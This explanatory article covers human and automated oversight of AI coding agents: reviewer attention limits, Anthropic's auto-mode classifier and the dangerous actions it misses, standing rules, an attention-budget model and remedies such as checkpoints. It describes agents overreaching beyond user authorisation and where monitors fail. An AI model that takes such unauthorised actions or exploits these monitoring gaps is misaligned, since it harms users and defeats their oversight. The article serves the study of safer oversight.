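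Programmers seem to miss silent defects at least as much from a lack of knowledge as from a lack of attention. Even an attentive beginner will miss a defect in refunds if they don't think to test one. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

People did about as much extra checking in the second round as in the first, but more of it led them to the defect. They had just seen the results of their first three tasks, and one participant said an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap. Feedback may therefore have helped, as it does in watchkeeping experiments. However, every participant received it, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement.

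A visible failure also seemed to make participants more careful, but a single correct task may have been enough to undo the effect. When a silent defect came immediately after a task that had failed the checks, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases, compared with 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

This result is fragile, though, because only six people contributed to the second figure and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, with 8% of people fixing the hardest defect and 75% the easiest. The difference remained significant after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, but they call it suggestive. Across all the tasks, people were about equally likely to fix a silent defect before and after they had seen a visible failure.

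Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. None of the watch's measures reliably separated the defects people fixed from those they missed. Some eye movements differed on average, but the differences disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared each person's successes with their own failures.

Time spent on the task was a better guide. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone to repairing the defect once they had found it. On the tasks where they fixed it, they also spent more of the time not typing (62% versus 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that treated constant activity as a sign of attention could easily misjudge who was paying attention.

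Four of the six tasks began with faulty code, far more than most programmers would expect from a good agent. Reviewers at work might do worse because they see fewer faults, or better because they know their own code and have to keep working with it.

### Letting software answer the prompts

Anthropic responded by taking most of the decisions away from the user. In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without asking, because reading changes nothing and the edits are easy to undo. Most other actions go to the classifier. It receives the user's request and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's reasoning, so the agent's justifications can't influence its decision. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass examines them.

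When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual prompts. Anthropic made the classifier-based mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

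In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work hasn't necessarily authorised it to overwrite the work's history.

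Even at these rates, the classifier could make a person's job easier. If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, it would block about 8 of them, along with 40 harmless ones. Someone who reviewed only the blocked actions would find danger in about one in six, instead of one in 1,000, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. But that reviewer would never see the other two dangerous actions.

In auto mode, the user no longer keeps track of what the agent is doing. If repeated blocks bring back the manual prompts, she has to judge actions in a session she hasn't been following, which is the out-of-the-loop problem. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, and says that auto mode is not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review". But someone who approves very little will get less practice for those reviews.

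The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He would rather run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could cause harm. A sandbox, an isolated space that limits what the agent can reach, provides some of this protection. Anthropic reports that sandboxing also cut the number of permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. However, someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and an agent that needs the internet or the rest of the computer has to run outside it.

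Reducing the number of prompts isn't always enough to prevent overreach. Yan let some participants set standing rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people with rules blocked only about 40% of overreach, compared with 60% for those who approved every action separately. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision for later, and they often said yes when asked. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, people had approved 133 themselves.

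It isn't clear why they were more permissive. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with safety. Automatic review blocked about 54% of overreach in the same experiment, so it did no better than people approving each action. Anthropic's 89% therefore shouldn't be taken as typical of automatic review.

### A budget for attention

A system can become less safe by asking its reviewer too many questions, if each question uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. A language model scored the risk of most of them, and the system asked the reviewer about any action that scored above a chosen threshold.

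The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until she reaches her capacity, C. After that, each further review makes her 2 percentage points less reliable, down to a minimum of 20%:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × reviews beyond C)

An operator with a capacity of 25 reviews is perfectly reliable for the first 25, 60% reliable by the 45th, and 20% reliable from the 65th onwards. The table shows how many dangerous actions get through at the best setting and when the system asks her to approve every action.

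| Capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A simpler calculation shows why asking less can help. Suppose that an action has probability p of being dangerous, the reviewer would catch it with probability r, and asking about it makes her less reliable by an amount d for each of the n dangerous actions still to come. Asking is worthwhile only if

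p × r > d × n

Suppose the operator is now 80% reliable, each question lowers her reliability by 2 percentage points, and she still has five dangerous actions to review. Another question would then reduce the number of those five she is expected to catch by 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. The system should ask only if the action is more than 0.1 / 0.8 = 12.5% likely to be dangerous.

No people took part in Turan's simulation, and its main result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a human study. Turan also labels about two-thirds of the actions as needing approval or a block, far more than on an ordinary working day. Because the set contains so many dangerous actions, even the best setting lets many through.

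Real reviewers may not start out perfect either. If Anthropic's testers are typical, a fresh reviewer catches 17% of dangerous commands and a tired one 5%, so asking her fewer questions could raise the catch rate by at most 12 percentage points. The gain might be larger if reviewers are also more likely to read prompts that seldom appear, but the model leaves that out. With an attention budget, the system certainly has to let some risky actions run unreviewed.

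### Helping the person who answers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents wears down the attention, judgement and skill needed to do it well. They accept that automatic checks can handle properties that require no judgement. For the rest, they want developers and employers to treat the supervisor's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. The table lists some of their remedies and the main drawback of each.

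| Remedy | What it might mean for a programmer | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | She records her own view first, or states what her approval depends on | Time on every decision, including the easy ones |
| Batch review | The agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes together | The chance to stop a harmful step before it happens |
| Monitoring | Her employer plants known errors or tracks how fast she approves | Privacy, and people may learn to satisfy the measure |
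| Practice | She regularly does some of the work without AI | Some of the speed that the agent was meant to provide |
| Breaks, rotation and shifts | She rests or changes tasks, and others share long jobs | Staff time and continuity |
| Role design | Someone who doesn't benefit from the result approves it, without volume targets | A second person's time |

They recommend combining several of these measures. Breaks and rotation, for instance, don't depend on a tired person noticing that she is tired. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns a page to read, while an agent asks its user to authorise an action as part of a longer plan.

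They don't test these remedies, which draw mostly on research into other kinds of work. Cognitive forcing has reduced overreliance on AI advice, and breaks have restored the attention of people watching dials, but neither result comes from studies of people approving an agent's commands. The second round of *Looks Fine to Me* is about the closest thing to a test of feedback, but it had no comparison group.

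*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested checkpoints, which resemble batch review, with 48 people who monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. In one condition, people could confirm the work only at the end. In the other, the agent also stopped for confirmation at points chosen to minimise the total expected time. People finished 13.5% faster with the checkpoints, and 39 of the 48 preferred them.

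Checking an agent's work partway through reduces rework because the user can catch mistakes before the agent builds on them. If an agent takes 30 steps and gets each one wrong 3% of the time, about 60% of its runs will contain at least one mistake. If it goes wrong at step 5 and the user looks only at the end, she may also have to redo the 25 steps that followed. If she checked every 10 steps, she would find the mistake at step 10, after only five more steps.

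The main results are about time and preference, and don't show whether people noticed more of the dangerous actions. The calculation also assumes the user can correct a mistake by repeating some work. That is true of a badly filled spreadsheet but not of a deleted database with no backup, so dangerous steps would need their own checkpoints.

Approving whole plans is similarly attractive because users already push back on 39% of them. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed an agent would follow its plan. A programmer who approves a sensible plan hasn't checked the commands that follow, and the agent may depart from the plan.

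Rotating reviewers could be especially awkward for coding agents. Air traffic controllers can swap places because they all know what a safe distance between aircraft is. A colleague who takes over a programmer's approval prompts can see that a command deletes a folder, but may not know whether the programmer wanted it deleted. The classifier's most common mistake was also about what the user had agreed to, so replacing the programmer with a fresher colleague could lose the knowledge that a human reviewer is best placed to provide.
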